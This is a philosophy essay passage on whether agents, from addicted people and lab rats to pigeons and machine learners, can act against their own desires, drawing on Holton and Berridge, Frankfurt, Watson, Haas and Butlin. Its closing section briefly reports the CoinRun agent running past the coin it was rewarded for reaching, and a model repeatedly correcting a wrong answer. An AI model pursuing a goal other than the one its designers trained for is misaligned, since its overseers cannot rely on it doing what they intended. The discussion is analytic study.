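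Holton and Berridge disagree about when the rat's desire for salt began. Holton is tempted to say that the rat formed a hidden desire at its first disgusting taste, and that a sodium shortage later triggered it. Berridge thinks the rat learned only that the liquid was salty. They agree that the answer depends on whether the first taste set off a dopamine signal. The recordings described earlier favour Berridge, because the taste of salt pushed dopamine neurons below their resting activity in rats with enough sodium.

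On the learning theory, a desire is what drives learning. The stored value that keeps the overtrained rat pressing is a result of that learning, not a desire, and the spoiled pellets no longer teach the rat to press. The rat therefore presses without desiring the pellets, but it gives up little by pressing, because it has only one lever. If a second lever offered water that it needed, pressing the first would go against what it desires. But rats with two responses to choose from tend to stay sensitive to devaluation, so the clearest laboratory habits are poor examples of action against desire.

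The theories differ more over the rod. Stimulated rats climbed a barrier to reach it, so they were not just making a fixed movement, and on the action theory they should count as desiring the rod. They also flinched at the shocks and avoided the rod once the laser was off, so they also desired to stay away from it. Smithies would compare them to the man with the radios, as he does with rats that eat food they seem to find disgusting, and there is no evidence that the thought of the rod pleased the rats that sought it out.

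On the learning theory, the answer depends on whether contact with the rod taught the rats anything as a reward would. The rats became attracted to scents from beside the rod, but the laser, rather than the contact, could have caused that. A better test would be whether a stimulated rat learns a new response that earns it only access to the rod.

Pigeons that keep pecking a key when pecking cancels their food respond more rigidly than these rats. Holton and Berridge point out that pigeons use an eating peck on a key that predicts food and a drinking peck on one that predicts water, and they infer that the pigeons desire the key itself. If they are right, the pigeon should count as divided under the action theory. But the form of the peck shows only which reward the key predicts, not whether the bird would do anything else to reach the key. If a pigeon learned to push aside a screen to reach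 a key that cancels its food, I would be wrong to say that its pecking goes against what it desires.

Heyes and Dickinson cite the same behaviour as one that belief and desire cannot explain. The critics Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal under omission gets food often enough to go on believing that its approach works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that one pigeon's pecking faded and returned in two full cycles over 40 trials. Food that arrives only when the bird holds back should weaken a belief that pecking works, but it revived the pecking. The table lists their test as "without" because nobody devalued the grain, so by that standard the experiments do not show that the bird desired it.

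Rats and pigeons presumably have no concept of goodness, which is a problem for the theory that desired things seem good. Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent value without any concept of it, and that almost every animal that can learn what is good for it has these feelings, perhaps even snails. The table assumes he is right, so the theory's entries match those of the pleasure theory throughout. If he is wrong, the theory implies that these animals have no desires to act against.

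The driver who wants fish but passes the shop out of habit is the only case that all five accounts count as action against desire. Even this verdict depends on what causes such slips. If slips are goal-directed but rely on outdated knowledge, as Buabang and colleagues hold, the driver is still trying to get fish but is mistaken about the route.

For the drug, two of the verdicts depend on whether it still appeals to the person, which people's reports rarely make clear. A person can expect not to enjoy a drink and still feel pleasure at the thought of it. A drug can also seem good to someone who judges it worthless. On these theories, the person in either case is divided, and acts against desire only if the drug has lost even this appeal. Heyes and Dickinson's test gives no clear answer, because drug-seeking involves planning but experiments that devalued cocaine had mixed results.

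The learning theory has a different difficulty with drugs. In *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder make desires central to a person's good will. If a drug can strengthen a desire without limit, a parent who neglects a child to get heroin would seem to care enormously about heroin and hardly at all about the child. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book calls this clash with our moral attitudes the main challenge addiction poses for the theory. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that the desire is weaker than the behaviour suggests. They have some room to say this under the theory's definition of desire, since a drug that releases dopamine chemically can drive learning whether or not the person represents it as a reward.

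### An urge that works like an intention

Holton and Berridge call the addicted person's urge a desire, but an unusual one. A person weighs most desires against others, and they fade if the person stops seeing any point in them. A wish to visit St Petersburg may disappear when the person decides that Moscow would be better. A craving persists even when the person believes that the drug is harmful and unpleasant. Like an intention, it leads to action unless the person stops it.

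They explain this with a model in which one system registers how good each food is and another controls how strongly the animal desires it. The first keeps a running average of the benefit and sends the second a signal after each new sample:

Signal = (new benefit − average so far) / number of samples, including the new one

Suppose three strawberries have had an average benefit of 5, and a fourth has a benefit of 9. The signal is (9 − 5)/4, so the desire for strawberries rises by 1. Now suppose a drug always has a benefit of 5, so the signal would be zero, but the drug chemically adds 0.5 to it with each dose. After 20 doses the desire has risen from 5 to 15, while the recorded benefit is still 5. The inflated number here is the strength of a desire, rather than a prediction of reward as in Redish's model, so the person need not expect anything good from the drug.

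Holton and Berridge think the same signal, which they identify with dopamine, also briefly strengthens whatever desire is active. That would explain why eating one peanut leads to eating another, even for a guest who has had enough.

Some argue that ordinary choice cannot explain relapse. People who have come through withdrawal no longer have to face it, and they know better than anyone how bad addiction is, so they should be the least likely to take the drug. Yet they are more likely to take it than people who never started. But whatever first led them to the drug, such as poverty or depression, may still be there, which weakens the comparison.

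People can resist these urges through self-control, which takes effort. Holton and Berridge suggest that pilots and anaesthetists do well under random drug tests because a single lapse has certain and immediate consequences. Someone with only vague worries about health can still think that one more dose won't hurt. People who believe that addiction has removed their control also have less reason to try to resist.

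On this account, an addicted person can be irrational in two ways. They may act against their considered judgement, as a compulsive gambler may, and the drug has corrupted the process that forms their desires, which gambling does not do directly.

Planning is the hardest thing for the account to explain. An urge that leads straight to action explains why someone takes a drink that is within reach, but it less easily explains why they spend an afternoon raising the money for one. Holton and Berridge can say that thinking about the drug keeps renewing the urge, but the urge must then guide reasoning about how to get the drug, as ordinary desires do.

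*Liking versus Wanting*, a draft that Carruthers left unpublished after a reviewer pointed out its overlap with Holton and Berridge, discusses planning more directly. It treats "wanting" as a goal that the brain adopts without first finding anything good about it. People usually adopt a goal by imagining their options and noticing which one appeals to them, but a cue can also set a goal without this step. The person then plans for it as they would for any other goal, and feels distress when something gets in the way.

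Carruthers sometimes decides that a game of solitaire will be his last, then finds himself starting another, although he is bored and willing to go back to work. He doesn't think habit fully explains such cases. People can usually stop a habit without distress once they notice it, and an addicted person who can't inject a drug may be satisfied by snorting it, which involves quite different movements.

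It is hard to show that the goal arises without any positive feeling. In *On Valence*, Carruthers says that such feelings need not be conscious. If so, a person who sincerely reports seeing nothing good in the drug may still have an unconscious positive response to it, and that response could have produced the goal in the usual way.

### Which desires speak for the person

If the addicted person has conflicting desires, they act against one of them whether they relapse or abstain. It is then unclear why relapsing should count as acting against what the person desires when abstaining would not.

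In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt answered this by looking at which desires people want to have. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug, he acts on his own desire but against his will. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. Unless rats have desires about their desires, the rats at the rod are wantons by this standard, so although they may have conflicting desires, neither desire is more truly theirs.

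Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If a person can be indifferent to a conflict between two desires, they can also be indifferent to a third desire about which of them should win, and adding a fourth would not help. Watson proposed that a person's values determine where they stand, meaning what they would defend when calm as part of a good life. A squash player who has just lost may want to hit the winner with the racquet without seeing any value in doing it. On this view, the unwilling addict acts against himself because he takes the drug without valuing it.

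But people's values can represent them badly. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and finds that he can't. Watson's theory implies that Huck's sympathy for Jim does not represent him, although it seems to be the best thing about him. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory handles this case better because it bases judgments of people on what they desire for its own sake, regardless of what they believe they should do. The theory is harder to apply to the unwilling addict, who also desires the drug for its own sake.

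### Weakness of will

Philosophers use "weakness of will", or akrasia, to mean freely doing one thing while judging that another would be better. This has puzzled them since Socrates, who thought that nobody knowingly chooses the worse option. If people's judgements about what is best move them to act, it is hard to see how they could act against those judgements.

Julia Haas, who introduces the field to philosophers in *Reinforcement learning*, proposed a solution in 2018 based on the brain's several ways of evaluating actions. Planning may favour one option while a cached value or a Pavlovian response favours another, and the agent does not always take the planned option. Someone can therefore sincerely judge that they should leave the cake but still eat it, because the judgement and the action come from different evaluations. The pigeon that values holding back at 1 but still pecks has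 a simple version of this conflict.

Haas's proposal explains how weakness of will is possible, but planning and better judgement are not the same thing. A person who books a table a week ahead in order to break a diet is using the planning system to give in to temptation, and may judge throughout that they shouldn't go. Habit can also support better judgement, as when someone who knows they should stay honest does so mostly from habit. To cover such cases, the proposal would need to explain what makes an evaluation the person's own judgement, the question on which Frankfurt and Watson disagreed.

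### Desire in artificial learners

A machine can act against its desires only if it has some. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained only to match correct answers are not. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning depends on what the outputs lead to. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring an agent to be able to model what its possible actions would bring about. A Q-learning system meets Butlin's standard but not this one.

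The pleasure theory is the most restrictive. Smithies holds that a being without feelings of pleasure has no desires, so a machine could act against its desires only if it were conscious. Activity associated with words like "outraged" during answer thrashing does not establish that a machine is conscious.

On the action theory, answer thrashing is the best candidate for a case that goes against what the agent desires. The model repeatedly tries to replace 48 with 24, which suggests a disposition to do what it takes to give the answer it calculated. Writing 48 looks more like a stutter, since the model does not appear to write it to achieve anything.

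The CoinRun agent runs past the coin its programmers rewarded it for reaching. On the learning theory, it desires the coin only if its own representation of the coin drove its learning. But the game's code detected the coin and issued the reward, and the agent's critic gave the coin no clear value, so this does not seem to be a clear case of acting against a desire. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin makes the related point that in simple networks the reward arrives after the network has processed its input and changes only the connections, so it doesn't affect that processing. To act against a desire on this theory, a machine would have to recognise its own goals, learn from reaching them, and then do something that frustrated them.

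In that work, Butlin mainly asks which machine states could be pleasant or unpleasant experiences if the machine were conscious. Such a state must evaluate something present or imagined, encourage the system to pursue or avoid it, and probably feed into further processing instead of causing an action directly. The output of AlphaGo's value network is a candidate, because it rates imagined positions and the search uses those ratings. The action values of a deep Q-network, a neural network that scores each available action, are less promising. They come at the end of the evaluation, and Butlin compares them to feeling motivated to act.

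If a rating of this kind is enough for something to seem good, a chess program can act against what seems better to it. The search that stopped after four continuations played the capture even though it rated the quiet move higher. A programmer can read both ratings, so the evidence is unusually direct. But someone who thinks that seeming good requires consciousness will not accept this evidence.

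Heyes and Dickinson's test doesn't require evidence of feeling, and experimenters have already given versions of it to artificial learners. Q-learning fails the test, so by this standard it has no desire to act against. A planner that adapts at once when an outcome loses its value passes, but it also acts on the new value, so it doesn't act against its desire. To do that, a system would have to combine the two methods, so that a change in an outcome's value altered its plans and some of its choices while an old response continued.

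Experimenters could test answer thrashing this way by telling the model that nothing depends on the answer to the triangle problem, or that any number will do. If it stopped trying to correct the 48, its earlier corrections would have depended on the value of getting the answer right. If it kept correcting itself just as persistently, the corrections might be as automatic as the error.
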